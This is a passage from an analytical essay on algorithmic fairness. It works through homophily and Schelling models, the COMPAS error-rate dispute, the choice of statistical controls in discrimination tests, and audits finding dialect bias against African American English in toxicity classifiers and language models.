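A recent model shows how the two meanings can slide together. Oliveira, Neuhäuser and Karimi (2024), in *Stronger together?*, study networks with a small minority group and a number, h, that sets how strongly its members connect with each other. They state that h covers several processes, including individual preference and "induced" homophily, which arises when people meet only in schools or workplaces made up mostly of one group. They then calculate how a rise in h changes the gap between the average number of connections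 in the minority and in the majority. In a network of N people with a minority share f, the gap changes at the rate

2Nf − N/2 − 1.

In a network of 1,000 people with a 20 percent minority, the rate is 400 − 500 − 1 = −101, so minority members lose about ten connections relative to the majority when h rises by 0.1. With a 30 percent minority, the rate is +99 and they gain about ten. The turning point in large networks is a minority share of 25 percent, and Oliveira and colleagues call the situation below that share a "homophily trap."

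The algebra is the same whatever produces h, but they describe the trap as a cost of "favoring" ties within the group, which fits only one of the processes they list. If h is high because an employer hires minority workers into separate departments, those workers haven't favored anyone. Someone who read h as a preference might try to help them by advising them to make more effort to mix, rather than by looking at the employer's hiring.

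Recommendation systems can make the effects of circumstances look like preferences. Suppose a town has equal numbers of Black and white residents who live on separate streets, and 90 percent of each person's friends are of the same race because friends live close by. A social network suggests friends of friends. The chance that a suggested person shares the user's race is 0.9 × 0.9 (a same-race friend's same-race friend) plus 0.1 × 0.1 (a friend of the other race who has a friend of the user's race), or 82 percent. A user who accepts suggestions without regard to race will add new friends who are 82 percent same-race. An engineer who compares this with the 50 percent of the town's residents who share the user's race could conclude that the user prefers people of the same race, and could train the next version of the system on that assumption.

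In this example, the suggestions are slightly more mixed than the existing friendships. They would be less mixed if the system ranked candidates by the number of shared friends, because people on the same street share more of them. Kurgan and colleagues make a similar point with simulated networks, in which connecting friends of friends preserved any initial separation. They also attribute online echo chambers to algorithms built on homophily, but acknowledge that Facebook's algorithms are a "black box", so their explanation remains a hypothesis about real platforms.

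### Schelling's model of segregation

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model in which segregation arises from individual preferences alone. He placed pennies and nickels, representing two races, on a grid with some empty squares. If a coin had too many neighbors of the other kind, he moved it to an empty square. As Kurgan and colleagues describe it, even a slight preference always led to marked segregation.

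A row of eight houses, with households from groups A and B alternating, is enough to show the mechanism. Each household is content if at least half of its next-door neighbors belong to its own group, and a household at either end has only one neighbor. Starting from the left, each discontented household in turn moves to the nearest place where it would be content, and the others shift to make room.

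| Moves so far | The row | Matching pairs of neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A B A B A B A B | 0 of 7 |
| 1 | B A A B A B A B | 1 of 7 |
| 2 | A A B B A B A B | 2 of 7 |
| 3 | A A B B B A A B | 4 of 7 |
| 4 | A A B B B B A A | 5 of 7 |

After four moves, every household is content and stays put. Five of the seven neighboring pairs now match, compared with an average of three under random placement. Each household wanted half of its neighbors to be like itself, but on average three quarters of them are. The row A A B B A A B B would have satisfied everyone with only four matching pairs, but nobody was looking for the most mixed arrangement because each household considered only its own position.

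Schelling proved that mild preferences can be enough to produce segregation. People who want no more than an even mix can end up in a much more divided town, so an observer can't infer from the division that anyone wanted it. For the same reason, cities may still be segregated years after a government repeals every discriminatory housing law. This makes the model worth studying even for someone who blames those laws for the original segregation.

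The model doesn't show that preferences caused segregation in any actual city. A landlord who reserved the four middle houses for group B would produce the same final row, even if no household cared who its neighbors were. Many landlords in American cities did restrict housing by race, and governments helped them. Albrecht and colleagues describe how zoning kept Black residents of Pittsburgh out of good housing elsewhere in the city, and how federal rules prohibited the financing of racially integrated housing until 1948. That year, the Supreme Court also ruled against covenants that barred the sale of homes to Black buyers.

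Kurgan and colleagues object that Schelling's model of segregation "recasts institutional racism as innocent personal preference." The objection applies to people who use the model as a history of American cities, and Kurgan and colleagues report that Schelling did use it to explain neighborhood "tipping," in which a majority-white area becomes majority Black. White residents could leave such areas partly because they had more money and because lenders and federal agencies helped them buy homes elsewhere, whereas the coins that represent residents on Schelling's grid are all equally free to move.

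The model's agents also all have the same preferences, an assumption that the Addison Terrace survey does little to support. Only 34 percent of white residents gave liberal answers, compared with 88 percent of Black residents, though the questions covered housing policy and how people got along, not the share of same-race neighbors that residents wanted. Preferences were not fixed either. Jahoda and West found that the white residents who wanted segregated housing were mainly people who had never lived in any other kind. Many white residents had expected trouble before they moved in, yet 280 of 357 said that the groups got along pretty well. A model that starts with fixed preferences can't represent people whose preferences result from earlier segregation.

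### Separating preference from opportunity

In network science, *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi, 2024) distinguishes choice homophily, a preference for similar people, from outcome homophily, the pattern of ties that a researcher can observe. If a town is 80 percent white and 20 percent Black and people make friends at random, white residents' friends will on average be 80 percent white, and Black residents' friends will be 20 percent Black. White residents would look strongly homophilous even though nobody has a preference.

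Sajjadi and colleagues' method counts each group's ties and considers every way those ties could connect people to calculate how many ties between groups to expect if people had no preference. If the real network has fewer, the method estimates a preference h between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is neutral. The researchers tested it on artificial networks for which they had set h, with groups that differed in size and sociability. The estimates were close to the true values, even when new members preferred popular people, but were somewhat distorted when people tended to befriend friends of friends.

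This corrects for group size and sociability, which are real sources of error, but not for housing the groups in separate buildings. If two groups are equally large and equally sociable, and 90 percent of ties are within a group, the method returns an h of about 0.9 whether residents avoided each other or a housing authority separated them. To interpret h as a preference, researchers therefore need to know where people live, work and go to school.

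Franz, Marsili and Pin (2018), in *Observed choices and underlying opportunities*, detected unequal opportunities without observing them directly by using the index H = (q − p)/(1 − p), where p is a minority's share of the population and q is the share of its members' ties that stay within the group. H is 0 if ties form at random and 1 if the group is completely separate. If the members of a tiny minority are scattered at random, they will rarely meet, so even a strong preference for each other can have almost no effect. H should then approach 0 as p approaches 0. If H stays well above 0 where the minority is very small, something must be bringing its members together.

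Franz and colleagues compared American states, using marriages recorded in surveys from 1980, 1990 and 2000. For Black Americans, the estimated value of H at a population share of zero was 0.64 in 1980, 0.51 in 1990 and 0.32 in 2000, so opportunities were unequal in all three years but became more equal. Preference, in their sense, was also strong: a same-race partner had about 31 times the weight of another available partner in 1980 and about 16 times in 2000, although both estimates have wide margins of error. Some of the couples in the 1980 data had married while their states still banned interracial marriage. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* reports that 41 American colonies and states had such bans when they were most widespread.

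In school friendships, they found preference but no clear sign of unequal opportunity for Asian or Hispanic students. They say the same of Black students, but the reported margin of error is 0.39, which, if it is not a misprint, is too wide to rule out a large effect. The calculation also takes each school's enrollment as given, so it leaves out how housing had already sent children to different schools. In its review of earlier research, *Redrawing the "Color Line"* (Cesare, Lee and colleagues, 2017) reports that one study of schools that did consider housing attributed about a third of the segregation it found to where students lived. Students tended to befriend others who lived within 250 meters, and those neighbors were usually of the same race.

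So this check, which naturalization makes seem unnecessary, changes the finding but does not reverse it. Preference and opportunity both matter, in proportions that depend on the setting. The part that Franz and colleagues attribute to choice should still be interpreted with care, because a friendship or a marriage requires two people. If white students reject a Black classmate, her friends will be mostly Black, and the method will count this as choice. Franz and colleagues accept that they measure the choices of the whole population, and those choices can include the racism that Chun says the concept conceals.

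### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument in algorithmic fairness concerns group differences in the chance of rearrest. COMPAS, sold by Northpointe, gives criminal defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2016 ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later court and jail records. Judges there used the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, following Northpointe's guide, and treats scores of 5 or more as higher risk. It takes defendants' race from the sheriff's records, although ProPublica did not know how officials had assigned it.

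| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher score (a false positive). Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have received a low score (a false negative). ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

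Northpointe replied by citing the positive predictive value, the share of people with higher scores whom police rearrested. This was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, so a higher score meant about the same thing for both groups. Three other researchers, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, found that COMPAS was also calibrated by race.

Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two results are connected by an identity:

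FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV is the positive predictive value, and p is the base rate, the share of the group that is rearrested. People with higher scores who are rearrested make up p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group, and people with higher scores who are not rearrested make up (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of the second quantity to the first is (1 − PPV)/PPV, and rearranging gives the formula.

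Suppose a risk score is applied to two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60 percent of the people it labels high-risk are rearrested (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 40 percent of those who are rearrested (an FNR of 0.4). If the base rate is 0.5, police rearrest 500 people, and the score correctly labels 300 of them high-risk. With a PPV of 0.6, it must also wrongly label 200 of the 500 people who are not rearrested, a false positive rate of 0.40. If the base rate is 0.3, the score correctly labels 180 of the 300 people rearrested and wrongly labels 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 0.17. Although the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, people who are not rearrested are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in the group with the higher base rate.

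In Broward County the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black defendants, the identity implies that the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27 percent, still far below the 45 percent for Black defendants. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for the scores themselves at about the same time. When base rates differ, a calibrated score that makes mistakes can't have the same average in both groups among people who reoffend and also among people who don't.

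The gap can still do harm despite these impossibility results. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives people with higher scores a longer sentence. If the difference is a year, Black defendants who are never rearrested would serve, on average, about two and a half months more than white defendants who are never rearrested. More serious criminal histories don't fully explain the gap. Among people without a new arrest, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

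Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while keeping their PPV at the white level, would also raise their false negative rate to about 70 percent. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to let the PPV differ between groups, for example by using different cutoffs, because a small difference in PPV allows much more similar error rates.

### How records produce base rates

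The base rate enters the identity as a given number, and Chouldechova describes it as something over which the designers of a score have no direct control, though they do have some control over how they count it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in how ProPublica handled dates when building its two-year dataset, which left too large a share of recidivists in it. Correcting the error lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the correction has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, each of which is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

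A larger problem is that arrest records don't show who committed a crime. Suppose 40 percent of people in both group A and group B reoffend, and police rearrest 75 percent of the reoffenders in group A but only 50 percent of those in group B. The recorded base rates are then 0.40 × 0.75 = 30 percent and 0.40 × 0.50 = 20 percent, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

A score with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups, measured against rearrest, can pass Northpointe's test on these records. It would give higher scores to 300 of every 1,000 people in group A and to 200 of every 1,000 in group B. An analyst would find a false positive rate of 17 percent in group A and 10 percent in group B, apply Chouldechova's identity and correctly conclude that the difference follows from the base rates, but would be wrong to conclude that group A is more dangerous. The calculation becomes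 naturalization when nobody feels a need to ask about the arrests because the identity already explains the gap in error rates.

ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply share a weakness. They disagreed about which ratio mattered, but both measured it against rearrest. Chouldechova calls this reliance on rearrest a key limitation of her own paper. According to FBI figures she cites, police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015, so many of the people counted as law-abiding may have reoffended without being caught. She warns that comparing error rates may be misleading if police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in the other.

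If Black and white defendants in Broward County had reoffended at the same rate, police would have to have been about 1.3 times as likely to catch Black reoffenders as white ones to produce the whole difference between the recorded base rates of 51 and 39 percent. For example, if 60 percent of both groups had reoffended, police would have needed to rearrest 85 percent of the Black reoffenders and 65 percent of the white ones. The FBI figures are consistent with a difference of that size, although they count crimes rather than people, and someone who commits several crimes has several chances of being caught. Wrongful arrests of Black defendants would reduce the difference required. If police instead solved fewer crimes in Black neighborhoods, the recorded rate for Black defendants would be too low.

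Watson-Daniels thinks the error is mainly in one direction because police watch Black and brown communities more closely. She also thinks scholars familiar with systemic racism could have predicted the result. She points to *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019), a study of predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime and decide where to send officers. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford call records "dirty data" when police departments produced them during documented periods of flawed, racially biased or unlawful practice. They identified 13 jurisdictions of interest and described Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County, Arizona, in detail.

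Richardson and colleagues selected their case studies because each combined extensive evidence of police misconduct with an interest in predictive software. The cases are therefore good evidence that unlawful policing can contaminate the data available to such systems, but they can't show how common the problem is or how large the distortion is in Broward County. Measuring that distortion would require evidence about offending that does not come from the police, such as interviews with victims or anonymous surveys in which people report their own offenses. Without such evidence, nobody can say how much of the 12-point difference in base rates reflects conduct and how much reflects enforcement.

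### When unequal errors are innocent

Defenders of risk scores can accept everything said about arrest data and still object to using error rates to test for bias. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, whose work on the statistical limits of fairness measures Watson-Daniels cites, argue that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group. The rates can therefore differ even when the groups have the same base rate. Suppose that a score measures everyone's true risk perfectly, that courts treat anyone with a risk above 50 percent as high risk, and that two groups, C and D, have 1,000 people each.

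| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk | 200 | 500 |
| People with a lower risk | 800 (35% each) | 500 (20% each) |
| Expected reoffenders | 400 | 400 |
| False positive rate | 13% | 33% |
| False negative rate | 70% | 25% |

Suppose 40 percent of people in each of two groups will reoffend. The court applies one cutoff to everyone, and a high score means a 60 percent risk in both groups. Yet people in group D who don't reoffend are two and a half times as likely to be classified as high risk as those in the other group, only because more people in group D are just above the cutoff. A judge who wanted equal false positive rates would have to treat two people with the same risk differently. This would be a strong reply to ProPublica if its figures were the only evidence against COMPAS.

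The reply depends on the score measuring true risk. In the earlier example with groups A and B, it didn't, because rearrest was a poorer record of reoffending in one group than in the other. A score trained on rearrest records could be perfectly calibrated to rearrest and still underestimate the risk of everyone in group B. A similar problem arises when developers use medical cost as the label for illness.

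It also matters how much the developers know about each group. The 800 people in group C with a 35 percent risk score may all have about that risk, or the developers may have collected too little information to tell people with a 10 percent risk from people with a 60 percent risk, so all of them get the average. The score is calibrated in both cases, since 35 percent of the 800 reoffend. In the second case, better information would change their scores and the group's error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel's defense therefore holds when the label captures conduct equally well in both groups and the developers have used equally good information about both. A company can't establish either condition by showing that its score is calibrated.

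In her interview with The New Inquiry, Chun proposes using COMPAS as historical evidence that the penal system is biased, and then trying to change that system. She contrasts risk assessments, which people treat as true and act on, with climate models, whose forecasts people try to prevent from coming true. Watson-Daniels also sees some value in algorithms that make hidden discrimination visible. But high scores for Black defendants are evidence of biased policing only to the extent that they result from enforcement rather than conduct. Chun's proposal and Northpointe's defense therefore both depend on comparing arrests with offending.

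## Cultural racism: disparities explained by behavior and culture

Fairness researchers have examined cultural racism less directly than the other frames. Watson-Daniels defines it but doesn't apply it to any particular study. The statisticians discussed below don't mention it, but they often divide a gap between groups into a part explained by behavior or circumstances and a remainder they count as discrimination. Applying the frame to that step extends Bonilla-Silva's theory. Research on dialect comes closer to the frame because several researchers connect their results to racial stereotypes, though they don't use his categories either.

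Bonilla-Silva counts even a sympathetic account of family life or habits as cultural racism if it leaves out discrimination. A statistician can also leave out discrimination by adding one variable to a calculation.

### Explained and unexplained gaps

In 2011, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, criticized methods that forced a model to accept equal shares of every group. They wrote the total gap as a sum:

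total gap = explainable part + "bad" discrimination

Their example is an imaginary university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Medicine accepts 20 percent of its applicants, and computer science accepts 40 percent. Because 80 percent of the women choose medicine and 80 percent of the men choose computer science, the university accepts 24 percent of women and 36 percent of men. Within each program, men and women have the same chance of admission, so the choice of program explains the entire 12-point gap. To equalize the overall acceptance rates, the university would have to favor women over men who had applied to the same program.

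Žliobaitė and colleagues then add bias, so that medicine accepts 25 percent of men and 15 percent of women, and computer science accepts 45 percent of men and 35 percent of women. The overall rates are 41 percent for men and 19 percent for women, a gap of 22 points. They estimate each program's unbiased acceptance rate as the midpoint of its male and female rates. The midpoints are 20 percent for medicine and 40 percent for computer science, so the explainable part of the gap is again 12 points and the remaining 10 are discrimination.

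That division depends on using the midpoints. With the programs' actual acceptance rates, 17 and 43 percent, the explainable part grows to 15.6 points and discrimination shrinks to 6.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject the actual rates because they already contain the bias. Most applicants to medicine are women, and the program treats women unfairly, which makes it look more selective than it should. Using its actual rate therefore counts some of the discrimination as explainable.

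Their method assumes that the law or an expert has already identified the explanatory variable, and that past decision makers discriminated only directly, by looking at a person's sex or race. The second assumption excludes the history that Bonilla-Silva wants people to consider, such as discrimination that affected which programs people could apply to.

Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, give the general rule behind such comparisons. Conditional parity holds if, among people with the same value of some variable z, the chance of each decision is the same for every group:

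P(decision | group A, z) = P(decision | group B, z)

A woman who says that her firm pays her less than men in the same position is asking for conditional parity, with position as z. She accepts that the firm may pay senior staff more. Mary, the student who wanted to compare credentials before calling a hiring decision discrimination, was also asking for conditional parity. Equal error rates are a special case in which z is the recorded outcome.

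The comparison can correct a mistake. In 1973, the graduate division of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of male and 35 percent of female applicants. Researchers who compared applicants to the same department found a small bias in favor of women. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants.

Ritov and colleagues' other example is less convincing. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that Black adults in Washington State were 2.8 times as likely as white adults to face a misdemeanor cannabis charge. Ritov and colleagues reply that this doesn't prove that police target Black people, because the groups may differ in how many people use cannabis. Their logic is sound, but they give no figures on use. Differences in use would explain the whole gap only if Black adults were 2.8 times as likely to use cannabis. A survey could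 test this, but until someone consults one, behavior is only a possible explanation.

### A lender's household score

Suppose a lender has 100 white and 100 Black applicants and gives each a "household stability" score based on how long they have lived at one address and kept one job. It approves 80 percent of applicants with high scores and 40 percent of those with low scores.

| Score | White applicants | White approvals | Black applicants | Black approvals |
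|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Low | 20 | 8 | 80 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 100 | 48 |

The lender approves 72 percent of white applicants and 48 percent of Black applicants, but it approves Black and white applicants with the same score at equal rates, so conditional parity holds exactly. The lender could report that household stability explains the entire 24-point gap, and a reader who takes "stability" to mean family values would conclude that Black applicants should change how they live.

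Now suppose that landlords had turned away Black tenants and employers had laid off Black workers first, and that without this discrimination, 60 of every 100 Black applicants would have had high scores. The lender would have approved 48 of those 60 and 16 of the other 40, or 64 percent of Black applicants. So earlier discrimination accounts for 16 of the 24 percentage points, even though the loan officers followed the same rule for everyone.

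*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes how the economists Bohren, Hull and Imas separate direct discrimination, which occurs in the decision under study, from systemic discrimination, which can arise earlier in a person's life or in another sphere. Total discrimination is the sum of the two. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) estimates that total discrimination costs Black workers $3,740 a year in earnings, of which $2,230 is direct. Reporting only the direct effect would omit the other $1,510, or 40 percent of the total. The accuracy of the estimate depends on comparing people with equal initial qualifications, which nobody can observe.

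### When a control is legitimate

Statisticians call a variable that they hold constant in this way a control. Whether household stability is a fair control depends partly on a moral judgment, as Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, make explicit. They draw a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. A resolving variable is one that race or sex influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory." A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads to it from the protected trait without passing through a resolving variable. (Whether race can be a cause at all is a separate dispute.)

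In the lender's case, race affects housing and employment, which affect the score, which affects approval. If people accept the score as a resolving variable, the approvals contain no unresolved discrimination. If they instead label the score a proxy, which in this framework means a variable that race affects and that should not affect the decision, the approvals are discriminatory, even though every number in the table is the same.

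Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even when everyone agrees which variables are resolving, no criterion based only on the observed data can always determine whether a model's predictions contain unresolved discrimination. This is because two different causal histories can produce identical records. To choose between them, an analyst needs knowledge from outside the dataset, such as how landlords in the town treated Black tenants.

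Some researchers would have outsiders choose the variables. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) reports a proposal to have courts choose them case by case. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends domain experts or law officers, and warns that conditional parity otherwise gives a decision maker "a tool to game the system." An outside expert has less reason to cheat than the lender, but may still share the assumption that unstable households are a cultural problem.

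The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. The legal scholar Ian Ayres later pointed out that comparing only applicants with the same education would probably shrink the racial gap but would not clear the company, because the diploma rule was the practice being challenged. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call the error this comparison creates included-variable bias. They add the example of redlining, in which lenders denied mortgages to people in minority neighborhoods. A study that controlled for neighborhood would find no discrimination.

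The right control therefore depends on the question. An investigator who suspects that loan officers treat Black applicants differently from white applicants with the same score should control for the score. If the complaint is that the score itself harms Black applicants without good reason, controlling for it assumes that the score is justified, which is the point in dispute.

Analysts can't drop all controls, since a lender has a legitimate interest in whether people repay. Jung and colleagues propose controlling for risk alone. They use everything known about each person to estimate the chance of the relevant outcome, such as repayment, and then compare people with the same estimated chance. Risk justifies at least part of the 24-point gap if the lender's low scorers default more often than its high scorers, and none of it if they repay just as reliably.

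Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped and 57 percent of the Black people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black pedestrians. The purpose of a frisk is to find a weapon, and Jung and colleagues estimated that 2.7 percent of stopped white pedestrians carried one, compared with 1.5 percent of stopped Black pedestrians. When they controlled only for this risk, the disparities were substantially larger than when they used every available control, such as location and the officer's stated reasons. With every control, the odds ratio fell to about 1.2, and an analyst could have concluded that circumstances explained most of the disparity.

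They also built an artificial dataset in which race had no direct effect on frisks, but officers responded to circumstances that poorly predicted risk. The true risk-adjusted ratio was 1.6 for Black pedestrians, but the analysis with all the controls found almost no disparity.

Risk adjustment exposes controls that have little to do with the purpose of a decision, but not those that predict the outcome because of past discrimination. If landlords' discrimination left Black applicants with less savings, those applicants may in fact be more likely to default, and the lender's caution will look justified after the adjustment. The lender can fairly say that it didn't cause the problem and that borrowers are worse off with loans they can't repay. This defends its decision but doesn't show that the applicants' culture explains the gap. An analyst can report the gap before and after the adjustment,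 along with any evidence of what produced the difference in risk.

### Questions about family, friends and attitudes

Some criminal risk questionnaires ask about a person's surroundings as well as their record. The questionnaire for COMPAS, the risk score whose error rates ProPublica and Northpointe disputed, asks whether a parent was ever sent to jail or prison, how many friends use illegal drugs, whether there is much crime in the neighborhood, and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. It does not ask about race. Officials use the answers partly to plan treatment and supervision, and only some answers count toward the recidivism score.

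The usual defense of such questions is that they help predict risk. An answer can be informative whatever caused it, and leaving out a good predictor may harm people whose risk the score then overstates. Jung and colleagues give the example that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. By the same reasoning, a man with a long record might benefit from questions that show he has a steady job and law-abiding friends.

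The main objection is that defendants don't choose their parents. Suppose a parent's imprisonment adds one point to a score, and 30 percent of Black defendants and 10 percent of white defendants have had a parent in prison. The question then adds an average of 0.3 points to Black defendants' scores and 0.1 to white defendants', for something none of them did. If police watched Black neighborhoods more closely a generation ago, part of that difference comes from how they policed the parents. If police still watch those neighborhoods more closely, the children are also more likely to be rearrested for the same conduct, which makes the question look like a better predictor of crime than it is.

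Bonilla-Silva criticized Ann for explaining Black students' results by family structure without mentioning discrimination. An official who treats a parent's prison record as evidence of a bad upbringing makes a similar inference. The developer can check this inference by removing the question about parents' prison records to see whether predictions get worse for each group, and by comparing the answers with offenses that people report in anonymous surveys. If the question passed both checks, it would be useful for deciding whom to offer help. The answer would still be a poor reason for a longer sentence, because the judge would be punishing someone partly for a parent's crime.

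Questions about attitudes at least concern the defendant's own views. But someone who has gone hungry may answer the question about stealing differently from someone who hasn't, and a defendant who guesses the question's purpose can lie.

### Dialect in toxicity classifiers

People also judge character from speech. African American English has its own grammatical rules. For example, "I be working" means the speaker works regularly. Because many speakers of African American English are Black, a program can respond to race through grammar without receiving race as an input.

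An early study by Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019), summarized by Field and colleagues, found that abusive-language classifiers trained on common datasets were more likely to label tweets as offensive if they contained features of African American English. Human annotators had labeled the training data, and the study also found that annotators were less likely to call such tweets offensive when told which dialect they were probably reading. A company could still have explained the disparity by claiming that Black users post more offensive tweets.

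That result shows that part of the recorded difference depended on the instructions. It doesn't establish which labels were correct, since annotators who were told about the dialect might have been lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced. A classifier trained on labels from annotators who weren't told would learn their reactions to the dialect and apply them to every user.

### The matched-guise test

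When researchers compare tweets by different people, the tweets may differ in content as well as dialect. The matched-guise test reduces this problem. *Aligning to What?* (2025) says Lambert and colleagues introduced the test in 1960. In the original version, listeners heard recordings in different languages or dialects and described the speakers' character.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the test for language models in *Nature* in 2024. They gave a model a tweet in African American English or in Standard American English and asked it to complete a sentence such as "A person who says this is ...". In one version of the test, the paired tweets had the same meaning. The researchers then compared the probabilities that the model gave to particular adjectives, using the logarithm of their ratio:

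log [P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | Standard American English)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 3 percent after the first tweet and 1 percent after the second, the ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. A positive average logarithm over many pairs of tweets means the model associates the adjective with African American English. Hofmann and colleagues found such associations for words like "dirty" and "lazy". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and judged them more harshly in criminal cases, although the prompts did not mention race.

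### Replications on newer models

The pattern persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organizations, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Törnberg wrote 35 pairs of short texts with the same content in each dialect and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers when the text was in African American English.

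| Judgment | Average change in percentage points | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Expresses anger | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The largest gaps are the easiest to defend because many employers consider only Standard English professional, so a model that rates the dialect as unprofessional may be describing that convention accurately. Törnberg is right that the dialect gives no linguistic basis for the penalty, but the convention can exist without one. The lower intelligence ratings are harder to defend because the texts had the same content. An audit that changed only the applicants' names would have missed the problem, since all 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with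 white names.

Törnberg created his texts from a list of grammatical features, so they may not resemble ordinary speech. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that artificial examples tend to underestimate the effects of the real dialect. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues avoided this problem in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) by using 2,019 real tweets and crowdworkers' translations of them into Standard English. They asked three older models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits.

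When the models rated one tweet at a time, they favored Standard English, but most differences were small or moderate. For articulation, the average difference was about 0.6 to 0.7 times the standard deviation of the differences, while for determination it was close to zero. The gaps generally grew when the models rated both versions together, and DeepSeek-V3's increased by about half on average. A test that presents one applicant at a time may therefore understate the bias that arises when an employer uses a model to rank applicants.

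A much smaller study shows how far models can differ. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 pairs of sentences, one in Standard English and one in African American English, and asked them to choose three adjectives for each writer from a short list. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "lazy" for 3 of the Standard English sentences and 10 of the African American English ones, and "stupid" for 1 Standard English sentence and 6 African American English ones. Phi-4 Mini chose "intelligent" for 15 Standard English sentences and 14 African American English ones. When asked to choose between software engineer and janitor, Claude Haiku chose janitor for 14 of the 15 African American English writers but divided the Standard English writers almost evenly between the two jobs. The other two models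 showed little or no difference between the dialects on that question.

The pairs are imperfectly matched. In one, "I am exhausted" becomes "I be tired as hell", which adds a mild swear word as well as changing the grammar. One of the supposedly standard sentences contains "ain't". With only 15 pairs, such flaws could affect the counts, but they can't easily explain Törnberg's or Kondapally's results, which come from other texts.

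One explanation for the pattern is training data. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), filters disproportionately remove African American English from training text, and it makes up 0.007 to 0.18 percent of documents in major datasets. A model trained on little text in a dialect may treat its grammar as mistakes. Models also "correct" the dialect without being asked, which Black users find hurtful, according to research cited in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. But scarcity alone wouldn't explain why a model chooses "lazy", since an unfamiliar sentence isn't evidence of how hard its writer works. Models could have learned that association from what people write about speakers of the dialect.

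These results matter for the choice of controls. Suppose an employer's model rejects more Black applicants, and the employer says it rejected everyone whose writing had an unprofessional tone. If an auditor accepts tone as an explanatory variable, the gap may disappear, as it did for the lender's household score. The problem is that in Törnberg's matched texts, the tone rating changes with the dialect even when the applicant says the same thing. An employer whose staff must write to clients in Standard English can test that skill directly. Under the reasoning in *Griggs*, an employer using such a test would have to show that the job requires the skill, which would be difficult for a warehouse job.

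## Minimization: discrimination narrowed to intent or to faulty data

A hiring model may mark down African American English for its tone even if the employer has nothing against Black applicants. People who use the minimization frame may then conclude that there was no discrimination, because they count only openly racist acts. Others blame the data the model learned from or cite a test the system passed. Any of these responses can be correct, and applying the frame to them extends Watson-Daniels's argument, since she finds minimization mainly in demands that scholars prove racism still matters.

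### Whether people blame an algorithm

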